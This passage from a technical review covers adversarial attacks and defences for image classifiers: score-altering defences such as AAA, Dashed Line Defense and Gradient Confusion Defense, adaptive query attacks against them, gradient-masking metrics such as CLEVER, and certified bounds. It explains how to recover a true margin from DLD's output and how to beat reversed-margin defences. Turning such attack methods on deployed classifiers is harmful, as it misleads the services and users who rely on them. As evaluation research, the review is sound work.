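The first version of this evaluation overstated the attack's strength. It ran the attack in several stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be up to ten times the limit. Fort found the error, and the table gives the corrected results. Zhang and colleagues now save the adversarial images and check them with a separate program that measures the change and runs the original defence.

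Some of the corrected attack's changes are recognisable, such as one that makes a cat look more like a dog, while others look like noise. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced interpretable changes but had little robustness under adaptive attacks. Interpretable gradients are therefore weak evidence of robustness, even though many robust models have them.

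## Altered confidence scores against query attacks

Output codes and CrossMax change how a classifier reaches its prediction. Other defences keep the prediction and change only the scores that users receive, in order to mislead score-based attackers and stall their search. But the decision boundary does not move, so every adversarial example for the original classifier still works.

### Reversing the reported margin

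Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed the first defence of this kind, AAA. Let L be the gap between the two largest logits, which equals the logit margin as long as the classifier is right. The linear version of AAA divides the possible values of L into intervals of length τ and reverses the slope inside each one:

```
D(L) = 2 · floor(L/τ) · τ + τ − L
```

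With τ = 8, AAA reports a true margin of 5 as 3 and a true margin of 4 as 4. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 has made progress but sees the reported margin rise, and so discards the step. Raising the true margin from 5 to 7 lowers the reported margin from 3 to 1, so a step in the wrong direction looks like an improvement. An attacker who keeps minimising the reported margin ends up with a true margin just below 8, where the reported margin is almost zero.

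For each query, AAA adjusts the logits over 100 optimisation steps to bring their margin close to the target D(L) and the top confidence close to a value calibrated by temperature scaling.

Chen and colleagues tested AAA-linear on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and τ = 6. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack, the defended network kept 80.59% accuracy, compared with 0.09% without a defence and 67.44% for an adversarially trained network. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 94.8%.

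An attacker who knows about the reversal can maximise the reported margin instead. Reducing the true margin from 5 to 4 then raises the reported one, as does every further step down to zero, where the prediction changes. The remaining obstacle is the edge of an interval. As the true margin falls past 8, the reported margin drops from almost 16 to almost 0, so an attacker who only maximises won't cross. In Chen and colleagues' own test, maximising for 100 queries lowered accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31%.

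Knowing τ makes the attack easier still. The formula is its own inverse, so applying it to a reported margin of 3 recovers the true margin of 5. The result is only approximate against the full defence, because AAA also adjusts the confidence.

### A sine curve and an attack that alternates

Chen and colleagues designed a second version, AAA-sine, to resist attackers who maximise. Its formula simplifies to

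```
D(L) = L + α · τ · sin(2πL/τ)          α = 0.7
```

With τ = 8, the reported margin rises as the true margin falls from about 5.7 to 2.3. Elsewhere in the interval, the two rise and fall together. An attacker who only minimises the reported margin gets stuck at a true margin near 5.7, and one who only maximises it gets stuck near 2.3. After 100 queries, AAA-sine kept 78.34% accuracy against ordinary Square Attack and 76.41% against the maximising version.

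An attacker can respond by alternating between minimising and maximising the reported margin. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) had the attacker start by minimising and switch after every 23 consecutive failed proposals. Maximising can lower the true margin from 5.7 to 2.3, and minimising can then lower it to zero. But the reported margin rises on both sides of 5.7, so maximising can also increase the true margin, which wastes queries. On RegNet-Y, an ImageNet classifier, alternating lowered accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% for AAA-sine and from 79.9% to 17.5% for AAA-linear.

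*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes nearly the same method as the Pendulum attack. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10,000 queries, it raised the success rate against AAA-sine from 45.80% to 81.42%. Successful attacks still took 2,946 queries on average, about 26 times as many as Square Attack needs on an undefended network.

### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues argue that any smooth stretch of the curve gives attackers a direction they can rely on. Their Dashed Line Defense (DLD) therefore jumps between two branches. With b = floor(L/τ) · τ, the lower end of the current interval, the reported margin is one of

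```
upper branch:   b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)
lower branch:   b + hτ − h(L − b)
```

The constant h, 0.3 by default, sets where the branches meet. Narrow bands within each interval determine which branch applies. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls on the upper branch and rises on the lower branch. The table compares the three mappings for τ = 8, with DLD changing branch every tenth of an interval.

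| True margin | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-linear | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| AAA-sine | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| DLD | 0.3 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

An attacker who tries to minimise the reported margin might start from a true margin of 6, which DLD reports as 6.6. A step to a true margin of 5 lowers the reported value to 0.9, so the attacker accepts it. The attacker is then stuck, because every smaller margin in the table has a reported value above 0.9. An attacker who tries to maximise the reported margin from 6 also gets stuck, because no smaller margin in the table has a reported value above 6.6.

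Fu and colleagues prove two results for a version that picks the branch at random, choosing the upper one with probability p. Let d be the most that one step can change the true margin, and suppose the attack starts from a margin of at least τ. An attacker who accepts only improvements then succeeds with probability at most

```
p^floor((τ − d)/d)
```

even with unlimited queries. For τ = 6, p = 0.5 and d = 1, the bound is about 3%. If d is greater than 3, the exponent is zero and the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Square Attack changes whole patches of an image at once, which can move the margin a long way. In the experiments, ordinary Square Attack succeeded against DLD on 9% to 28% of images, so the conditions for a 3% bound evidently didn't hold.

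The other result gives a minimum for the expected number of times that attackers who alternate change direction. This minimum is two for the same values of τ, p and d. The result does not limit these attackers' chance of success.

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images that each network had classified correctly, with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Besides the ordinary and alternating versions of Square Attack, Fu and colleagues tried two that sometimes accept a worse result in order to escape traps. One does so half the time. The other uses simulated annealing, which accepts worse results less often as the search goes on. The table gives accuracy under attack for RegNet-Y:

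| Version of Square Attack | No defence | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| Alternating | 6.9% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 77.7% |
| Accepts worse results half the time | 32.4% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 66.3% |

Fu and colleagues describe DLD's lowest accuracy, which is well above AAA's, as the equilibrium of a game between attackers and defenders. But that accuracy comes from simulated annealing, an attack too weak to establish how much protection DLD gives. Across the three networks tested, annealing left 60.9%, 66.3% and 81.4% accuracy with DLD, and 58.1%, 61.5% and 78.0% with no defence.

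None of these attacks uses DLD's formula, which has a serious weakness. The upper branch never goes below b + hτ and the lower branch never goes above it, so the reported value shows which branch produced it. In the example, the dividing line is 2.4. A reported margin of 0.9 comes from the lower branch, so the true margin is (2.4 − 0.9)/0.3 = 5. A reported margin of 6.6 comes from the upper branch, so the true margin is (6.6 − 2.4)/0.7 = 6.

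An attacker who knows τ and h can thus recover the true margin from a single query, wherever the bands are, and use it to run an ordinary attack. Fu and colleagues assume that attackers can't tell the branches apart, and they did not test this attack. The attack would be harder against a service that kept τ and h secret.

The paper considers repeated queries against the random version. An attacker can resubmit an image until two different answers appear and then use the larger one, which must come from the upper branch. The paper says this takes five queries per image when p = 0.5, though the expected number for a fair coin is three. It recommends the fixed bands for this reason, but the dividing line reveals the branch in both versions.

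### Random noise and attackers who average

Other defences make the scores unreliable by adding randomness. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds Gaussian noise to every image a user submits. A score-based attacker compares the scores of two nearby images, and the noise changes both. In Qin and colleagues' analysis, protection depends on the size of the noise relative to the attacker's probing steps. If the noise is much larger than the steps, it accounts for most of the difference in scores. Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on noisy images so it could tolerate more noise.

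Attackers can submit the same image several times and average the scores, as in Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Averaging ten independent scores cuts the noise to about a third but takes ten times as many queries.

Dashtbani and colleagues proposed random logit scaling, which multiplies all the logits by a new random number m for each query. This is equivalent to using a random temperature, so the predicted class never changes. They compared it with adding noise to the image, to the network's internal features or to the logits, using Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.05. The last three columns give the attack's success rate over 1,000 steps, with one, five or ten queries averaged at each step.

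| Defence | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | 1 query | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image noise, 0.01 | 0.78 | 56.76% | 77.36% | 82.70% |
| Image noise, 0.02 | 3.44 | 57.01% | 67.19% | 74.17% |
| Feature noise | 0.64 | 58.90% | 66.81% | 71.59% |
| Logit noise | 0.44 | 56.51% | 66.41% | 69.91% |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 40.48% | 50.50% | 55.48% |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 36.34% | 41.22% | 42.53% |

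Averaging helps against every defence in the table, but least against random scaling with the wide range. But averaging is a poor way to undo a multiplication. An attacker could instead use the difference-of-logits ratio, which doesn't change when the logits are multiplied by m. In Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, the service returns the scaled logits, so one query would be enough to cancel m. If the service returned probabilities, the attacker could compute the same ratio from their logarithms, unless a large m made the smaller probabilities round to zero. The attacker would then have to repeat the query until a small m came up.

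Noise in the image has an advantage over altered scores because it can change the predicted label. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) points out that label-only attackers spend much of their time near the decision boundary, where even slight noise can flip the label. The noise also reduces accuracy for honest users. In Fu and colleagues' tests, noise of 0.01 made the three networks misclassify between 1.4% and 2.6% of the images they had previously classified correctly.

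### Gradient Confusion Defense

Javeri and colleagues designed their Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) to be deterministic, so that attackers have no randomness to average away. Let f be the gap between the two largest probabilities in the true output p, and f̃ the same gap in the returned output p̃. For each query, GCD tries to solve

```
minimise over p̃:   ∇f · ∇f̃
subject to:        ‖p − p̃‖₁ ≤ ξ,   p̃ a valid set of probabilities
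```

Both gradients are with respect to the image. If their product is negative, an attacker who follows the gradient to lower the returned scores raises the true ones. The limit ξ caps the total change in the probabilities, and a separate correction keeps the top class the same.

The exact problem is circular, because ∇f̃ depends on how the defence would answer for neighbouring images. Javeri and colleagues therefore assume that the altered logits respond to the image in the same way as the original ones. With J for the derivatives of the logits with respect to the image, they compute a target direction in terms of the logits,

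```
target = −JᵀJ ∇_z f
```

and look for the p̃ whose own gradient, under that assumption, aligns best with it. On ImageNet they adjust only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time. The defence adds about 15% to the time per query.

GCD's limit on the change in probabilities, ξ, was set to 0.5, but the measured change on 1,000 ImageNet images averaged 0.58 and reached 1.25. GCD rescales the probabilities and corrects the top class after the optimisation, which may be why the outputs exceed the limit. An average change of 0.58 means that 29 percentage points of probability move from some classes to others. The average change was 0.33 for random scaling, 0.28 for AAA-sine and 0.11 for image noise.

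The next table gives attack success rates on a CIFAR-10 network, with at most 1,000 queries per image. SignHunter estimates only the sign of each gradient component, Bandits reuses information from earlier gradient estimates, and BruSLe changes a small number of pixels.

| Attack | No defence | AAA-sine | Random scaling | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, L∞ | 99.38% | 43.41% | 47.31% | 30.71% |
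| Square, L2 | 87.76% | 9.77% | 12.76% | 4.15% |
| SignHunter, L∞ | 98.97% | 32.09% | 21.06% | 14.53% |
| Bandits, L∞ | 98.03% | 38.08% | 25.11% | 28.12% |
| BruSLe, L0 | 79.78% | 66.78% | 51.77% | 38.59% |

GCD's advantage was less consistent on ImageNet. On a vision transformer, GCD cut the success rate of Square Attack under the L∞ limit from 97.90% to 33.83%, but AAA-sine cut it to 26.74%. AAA-sine also did better against SignHunter, which succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 21.44% against GCD.

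Javeri and colleagues attribute these results to misaligned gradients, but the angles they measured are modest. During 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction implied by GCD's scores differed from the true one by about 25° to 28° on average. Any direction less than 90° away still leads downhill. According to their analysis, an attacker using random search with very small steps misjudges a share of proposals equal to the angle divided by 180°. At 28°, that is about 16%, so the attacker should still make progress. Square Attack takes large steps, so abrupt changes in the returned scores may matter more than the angle.

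The adaptive tests were also weak. On the vision transformer, Square Attack with EOT succeeded on 24.04% of images and the Pendulum version on 30.12%. Both rates are below the 33.83% for plain Square Attack, assuming the adaptive versions used the same L∞ limit, which Javeri and colleagues don't state. EOT averages the answers to ten identical queries. Against a deterministic defence, all ten answers are the same, so averaging can't help and only uses up queries. The Pendulum attack was a response to AAA's oscillating curve. It took almost 3,000 queries on average when it succeeded against AAA-sine, but Javeri and colleagues capped their attacks at 1,000.

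Neither attack was therefore adaptive in the sense of exploiting how GCD works. All these figures come from GCD's developers, one of whom, Sadeghzadeh, also worked on random logit scaling and the Pendulum attack. Tests by outside evaluators with a larger budget and an attack built around GCD's optimisation would provide stronger evidence.

### Query costs and attacks that ignore the scores

The developers of these defences disagree about which attackers matter. Chen and colleagues distinguish protection in practice from robustness to the worst permitted change to an input. They argue that real attackers don't know which defence a service uses and would need queries and effort to find out. Fu and colleagues reply that a defence should be judged by how well it performs against an attacker who adapts to it.

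Slowing attackers down is a reasonable goal when the model is secret and a service can limit, charge for or monitor queries. Without a defence, score-based attacks are cheap. These are the average numbers of queries per successful attack in Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, with ε = 0.05:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 115 | 74 |
| SignHunter | 213 | 314 |
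| Bandits | 213 | 428 |
| NES (gradient estimation) | 347 | 1,406 |

The average number of queries per successful attack is a poor measure of a defence because it leaves out failed attacks. Under GCD, this average fell from 112 to 11 for Square Attack on CIFAR-10, presumably because the attack now succeeded only on the easiest images.

Label-only attacks usually need thousands of queries. Chen and colleagues compared Square Attack with RamBo, a label-only attack, on a CIFAR-10 network. Each attack had 2,500 queries, and the table shows the accuracy that remained:

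| L2 limit | RamBo, no defence | Square, no defence | Square, AAA-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.78% | 18.75% | 92.63% |
| 1.0 | 94.74% | 2.22% | 90.01% |
| 1.5 | 94.10% | 0.31% | 82.38% |
| 2.0 | 69.50% | 0.02% | 72.99% |
| 2.5 | 10.38% | 0.01% | 63.46% |

They concentrated on score-based attacks because RamBo did poorly at small limits. But AAA hardly ever changes a label, so RamBo should do about as well with the defence as without it. The defended network's robust accuracy at a limit of 2.5 is therefore at most about 10%, rather than the 63.46% measured with Square Attack. A larger budget would probably strengthen RamBo at the smaller limits too.

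Transfer attacks can need fewer queries. Papernot and colleagues trained their substitute network with only 800 labels from Amazon's service. White-box attackers can ignore the altered scores and differentiate the original logits. Chen and colleagues accept that AAA offers no protection against label-only, transfer or white-box attacks. They add that AAA would raise a model's accuracy under AutoAttack in an "undesirable manner", since the model would be no more robust.

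Attackers can switch to a method that ignores the scores, so altering the scores can't make an attack harder than the easiest such method. A service could also force attackers to use these methods by returning only labels, which wouldn't mislead anyone. Altering the scores is therefore useful only if honest users need scores and can still rely on the altered ones.

### Calibration for honest users

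Dashtbani and colleagues measured expected calibration error on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| Defence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.68% |
| AAA-sine | 2.20% |
| Logit noise | 2.63% |
| Feature noise | 2.67% |
| Image noise, 0.01 | 3.02% |
| Image noise, 0.02 | 4.54% |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 4.01% |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 4.48% |

AAA-sine improves calibration because it includes temperature scaling, which a service could also use without the defence. Dashtbani and colleagues advise against relying on random scaling alone where users depend on accurate confidence. Javeri and colleagues report how much GCD changes the probabilities, but they do not report its calibration error.

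An average can also hide large errors on individual inputs. Fu and colleagues guarantee only that DLD changes the margin by at most τ, and their default τ of 6 is large on the logit scale. With two classes, true margins of 5.85 and 5.90 both give a confidence of about 99.7%. At the default settings, DLD changes the first to 5.895, which still gives 99.7%, and the second to 0.03, which gives 51%. A hospital that sent uncertain scans to a specialist would refer the second patient but not the first, although the classifier's original confidence was about the same for both.

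## Numerical measures of gradient masking and robustness

Every robust accuracy in the earlier cases depends on the attack used to measure it. Several researchers have therefore looked for measures that evaluators can compute from the model without a strong attack. Most of these measures rely on gradients, so masking can distort them too.

### CLEVER

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates how far an attacker must move an input to change its class. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on this distance, while CLEVER estimates a lower bound, within which there are no adversarial examples.

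The logit margin can't fall faster than its steepest slope. For an input x with predicted class c, this gives

```
g_j(x) = z_c(x) − z_j(x)
L_j    = largest value of ‖∇g_j(x′)‖_q for x′ within a distance R of x       1/p + 1/q = 1
safe distance = min( min_{j≠c} g_j(x) / L_j , R )
```

Here p is the norm that measures the change. For L2 changes, q is also 2, and for L∞ changes, ‖·‖_q is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the margin is 6 and the slope never exceeds 3 within a distance of 5, an attacker has to move the input by at least 2. This lower bound is guaranteed because it uses the largest slope in the whole neighbourhood. Shafahi and colleagues' ε_L is a similar ratio, but it is an approximation because it uses only the slope at the image itself.

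Finding that largest slope exactly is infeasible for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points within R = 5 and keeps the largest gradient norm from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the 500 values and uses that upper end as L_j. The fit extrapolates beyond the steepest slope in the sample, but the sampling requires 512,000 gradients for each wrong class.

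CLEVER uses logits, but the oversized logits of defensive distillation don't distort its score, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the margin and the slope equally. On a small CIFAR-10 network, distillation raised the average L2 score from 0.072 to 0.130, and the average change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed rose from 0.195 to 0.285. On MNIST, the score rose from 0.721 to 0.865 and the change from 1.500 to 1.548. Weng and colleagues concluded that distillation makes networks more resilient, though the gains are modest, as they were in Carlini and Wagner's own tests.

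Some of the other scores can't be lower bounds. The next table compares average L2 scores with the average size of successful attacks on an MNIST network defended with bounded ReLU, which caps neurons' outputs.

| Target class | CLEVER score | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| Random | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| Second most likely | 1.583 | 1.404 |

The attack succeeded on every image, so CLEVER must have overestimated the safe distance on at least some of them. This may be because a neuron above its cap has no gradient. But CLEVER also failed on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, where its average score for the second most likely class was 0.599 but the attack needed only 0.262.

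### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a classifier that CLEVER would wrongly judge to be highly robust. It takes an ordinary, vulnerable network g and rounds each pixel before g receives it:

```
h(x) = ceil(c·x) / c          for example, c = 255
f(x) = g(h(x))
```

The function h is a staircase with 255 steps. Rounding moves each pixel by less than one brightness step, so f has practically the same adversarial examples as g. But the staircase is flat everywhere except at the jumps, and a random point almost never lands on a jump. The gradients CLEVER samples are therefore all zero, as they would be for a constant function, and its formula gives f a score of R, the highest possible value.

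The theorem behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, because their slope has no limit. Goodfellow avoided this objection by replacing each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. The true L_j is then finite but very large, so the theorem correctly gives a tiny safe distance. CLEVER still misses the ramps if they are narrow enough. For an MNIST image, its 512,000 samples contain about 400 million pixel values. If the ramps cover one ten-billionth of the pixel range, there is roughly a 96% chance that none of those values lands on a ramp.

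Numerical rounding can cause the same failure without a deliberate staircase, for instance when neurons saturate and their gradients become zero. CLEVER does not flag this, so an evaluator can't tell from a good score whether the model is robust. Goodfellow summarizes the problem as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the objection and calls it a soundness problem.

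### The reply from CLEVER's developers

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that an evaluator with full access to the model can handle the staircase. They used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), with the identity function in place of the rounding step on the backward pass. They added that CLEVER avoids the softmax and, because it samples many points around the image, probably reaches beyond any small region with masked gradients.

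They tested BPDA on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two kinds of preprocessing. The table gives average L2 scores.

| Preprocessing | Second most likely class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Rounding to 3 bits per colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

With BPDA, neither kind of preprocessing raised the CLEVER score, so neither was mistaken for a real defence. This resolves the problem in the staircase example if the evaluator knows about the staircase and has a good approximation to it.

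BPDA doesn't answer the objection about silent failures. It can't help when a network has learned to mask its gradients, or when neurons deep inside it saturate, because there is no separate component to replace. With BPDA, the theorem also no longer applies to the classifier that users query. The sampled slopes belong to the network without the rounding step, so their maximum doesn't establish anything certain about the classifier that includes it.

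The same work introduced a second-order score, which also takes account of how quickly the slope changes. It uses the slope b at the image and an estimate a of the largest curvature nearby:

```
safe distance = min( ( −b + √(b² + 2a·g_j(x)) ) / a , R )
```

The estimate of *a* again comes from random samples, and a staircase function has no slope or curvature except at its jumps, so the new score could fail in the same way. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of methods for bounding a network's steepest slope, still includes CLEVER as a way to estimate robustness without running an attack.

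### Five metrics for masked gradients

Gomes tried to measure masking itself. His work proposes five metrics, each averaged over many images:

```
gradient norm             ‖∇CE(x, y)‖₂
FGSM–PGD similarity       cos( δ_FGSM, δ_PGD )
robustness information    cos( ∇m(x), ∇m(x′) )          m = z_new − z_old
linearisation error       |ẑ(x + δ) − z(x + δ)| / |z(x + δ)|
PGD collinearity          average over i of cos( δ_i, δ_{i+1} )
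```

FGSM–PGD similarity compares the change from one gradient step with the change from ten-step PGD. If the first gradient is a good guide, the two changes point in similar directions. Robustness information compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at x′, the closest adversarial example that the DeepFool attack can find. The linearisation error measures how far a linear prediction ẑ of the top logit is from the real value z after a change δ. PGD collinearity is high if consecutive PGD steps keep going in the same direction. Li and colleagues tracked a step-wise similarity in TRADES that is based on the same idea.

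Gomes computed the metrics for 25 CIFAR-10 networks and judged six of them to be masked. These included networks trained on one-step attacks, a network trained with gradient clipping, and two published defences, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation. The table gives the range of each metric, with ε = 8/255 where a limit applies:

| Metric | 6 masked networks | 16 other defended networks | 3 undefended networks |
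|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.021–0.742 | 0.008–0.052 | 0.068–0.254 |
| FGSM–PGD similarity | 0.07–0.48 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.06–0.29 |
| Robustness information | 0.14–0.79 | 0.51–0.91 | 0.34–0.78 |
| Linearisation error | 2.0–11.3 | 0.09–1.1 | 3.9–5.4 |
| PGD collinearity | 0.06–0.31 | 0.43–0.68 | 0.04–0.17 |

Gomes recommends FGSM–PGD similarity and PGD collinearity. Both measures, along with the linearisation error, separate the masked networks from the other defended ones without overlap. The two groups do overlap on gradient norm and robustness information.

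The undefended networks score about as badly as the masked ones, yet PGD reduces their accuracy to zero, so their gradients help find adversarial examples. The metrics therefore detect a sharply curved loss surface, whether or not the curvature stops an attack. A bad score can raise suspicion of masking in a network that resists PGD, but the metrics can't identify masking on their own. Gomes notes that the values depend on the architecture, so an evaluator first needs a reference value from a robust network of the same type.

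The evidence is also partly circular. Gomes labelled networks as masked mainly because FGSM did much worse than stronger attacks, then judged the metrics by how well they correlated with that same difference. A metric that compares FGSM with PGD should do well on this test.

None of the five measures would detect a saturated softmax. For the linear classifier with its logits multiplied by 100, FGSM and PGD move the input in the same direction as long as the gradient doesn't round to zero, and the linearisation error is zero. The classifier's tiny gradient norm would count as a good sign. Gomes did not test a distilled network.

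### The path of a PGD attack

Other researchers have looked for information in the intermediate steps of an attack. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD on three small convolutional networks for Fashion-MNIST. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Their accuracies under PGD with three restarts were:

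| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For 3,000 correctly classified images per network, Durgule recorded the loss, the cosine similarity between successive gradients, and the step at which the prediction first became wrong. The two adversarially trained networks had nearly the same average loss curve, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Because their accuracy at ε = 0.2 differed by 60 points, Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably distinguish robust networks from weaker ones.

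The comparison mixes two values of ε. The loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar curves. Loss curves at ε = 0.2 might have shown a clear difference between the networks.

Gradient similarity at the first step averaged 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, although the second was slightly more accurate under the same attack. A network can therefore have high accuracy under PGD even when its successive gradients disagree, which complicates the use of metrics such as PGD collinearity. Durgule ran neither AutoAttack nor a gradient-free attack, so some of that accuracy could come from masking.

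The number of steps before the first wrong prediction separated the three networks best. The ordinary network usually failed after one step, while the network trained at ε = 0.2 still classified many images correctly after all 20. But this measure records the attack's success in more detail, so it isn't independent evidence. If masked gradients stall PGD, the network will also classify images correctly through the last step.

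### Structural Gradient Alignment

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, propose Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), which needs only one gradient per image. They start from the observation that the input gradients of robust networks tend to follow the shapes in a picture, while those of weaker networks look more fragmented. SGA measures this as follows:

1. Take a photograph, which needs no label, and compute the gradient of the loss for the model's own prediction.
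2. Replace each gradient component by its sign, setting the smallest ones to zero if desired.
3. Smooth the photograph and the gradient in the same way, and mark the strongest edges in each.
4. Measure how well the two sets of edges, A and B, coincide, for example with the Dice similarity 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|).
5. Average the result over about ten photographs.

Steps 2 to 4 have 4,608 possible settings. Without any known robustness ranking, the method picks the setting that spreads out the models' scores the most.

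Wang and colleagues tested SGA on 38 models in four groups. They measured pairwise agreement, the share of model pairs that SGA put in the same order as 50-step PGD. Random guessing would give about 50%. The table compares it with CLEVER, using ten photographs of faces or places:

| Models | SGA, faces | SGA, places | CLEVER, faces | CLEVER, places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 image classifiers, L2 | 96.9% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
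| 14 image classifiers, L∞ | 86.5% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 84.9% |
| 7 vision-language classifiers | 80.1% | 76.9% | 74.1% | 72.6% |
| 5 models that answer questions about images | 76.2% | 69.9% | 40.6% | 45.3% |

SGA averaged 83.72%, or 85.36% when the known order of a few models guided the choice of setting. The best setting for each batch would have given 97.82%, but finding it requires the full ranking that SGA is supposed to predict. The high agreement in the first group is limited evidence, because 12 of its 13 models come from one earlier study and differ only in size and training ε. The last group has only ten pairs.

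Wang and colleagues did not test SGA on models known to mask their gradients. All but three of the models had adversarially trained image networks, and for the 14 L∞ classifiers, PGD and AutoAttack disagreed about only three of 91 pairs. Severe masking in that group would probably have caused more disagreement. The reference ranking is also a problem, because if masking made both PGD and SGA overestimate a model's robustness, the two would agree and the test would count this as a success.

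SGA uses only the signs of the gradient, so its formula suggests that shrinking the gradient would have no effect under most settings unless rounding makes the gradient zero. Goodfellow's staircase would give a zero gradient and a Dice similarity of zero, even if the network behind the staircase were robust. SGA would then err in the opposite direction from CLEVER. It is an open question how SGA would score a network with a jagged loss surface, such as one trained with logit squeezing.

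SGA's main attraction is speed. It ranked the 14 L∞ classifiers in about 18 seconds, whereas AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to test one of them on 1,000 images. But SGA only ranks classifiers within a group and doesn't measure their robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues present it as a first screening before full attacks or certification.

### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no permitted change to a given image can alter the prediction. Verification computes a lower bound on the logit margin over the whole permitted region, and if that bound is positive, no attack within the region can succeed.

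For a linear classifier, the bound is exact. The example with a margin of 0.2 had weights whose absolute values summed to 10, so its smallest possible margin is 0.2 − 10ε. The prediction is therefore safe for any ε below 0.02. Multiplying the logits by 100 hid the gradient but does not change this certified limit, because the smallest margin becomes 20 − 1,000ε, which is also positive for any ε below 0.02.

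In a deep network, a simple verifier calculates the range of values that each neuron can take and passes these ranges from layer to layer. The ranges soon become too wide. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but a verifier that treats them separately allows anything from −2 to 2. Such a verifier can fail to certify an image that is safe. Exact methods avoid this problem but are much slower. In 2018, Weng and colleagues wrote that verifying one input could take a few hours on a network with only a few hundred neurons.

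Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier, one that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and returns the most common prediction. If the network predicts the winning class on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, no L2 change smaller than

```
r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r is 0.64. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, this covers an L∞ change of only about three brightness steps, since changing every value by that much already gives an L2 distance of 0.64.

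Smoothing relies on random samples, as CLEVER does, but it estimates the share of noisy inputs that receive a given label, while CLEVER estimates the maximum gradient norm. A few thousand samples give a reliable lower limit for a share, with a known probability of error, for any network. Sampling can't give a similar guarantee for a maximum, because any number of samples may all miss a steep ramp. Smoothing also uses only predicted labels, so masked gradients can't affect it.

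### How attacks and certificates bracket robust accuracy

An attack and a certificate together give a range for the true robust accuracy. Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier on 1,000 images, once with a strong attack and once with an attack that masked gradients have crippled:

| | Strong attack | Crippled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 120 | 120 |
| Fooled by the attack | 330 | 30 |
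| Neither fooled nor certified | 200 | 500 |
| Certified | 350 | 350 |
| Upper bound on robust accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| Lower bound on robust accuracy | 35% | 35% |

With the strong attack, the true robust accuracy on these images lies between 35% and 55%. A better attack would lower the upper end, and a tighter verifier would raise the lower end. Masking raises only the upper end, so the evaluator with the weakened attack gets a range of 50 points instead of 20. The lower bound is still valid, but the evaluator can't tell from the range alone whether the attack or the verifier made it so wide.

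The two bounds must come from the same classifier, the same images and the same perturbation limit. For many large models, only one is available. MeanSparse Swin-L, a 2024 ImageNet model, is the most robust of the 14 L∞ classifiers in Wang and colleagues' study. It classifies 78.80% of unaltered images correctly and keeps 58.92% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. The study lists no certified accuracy for it, so on these figures alone, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 58.92%.
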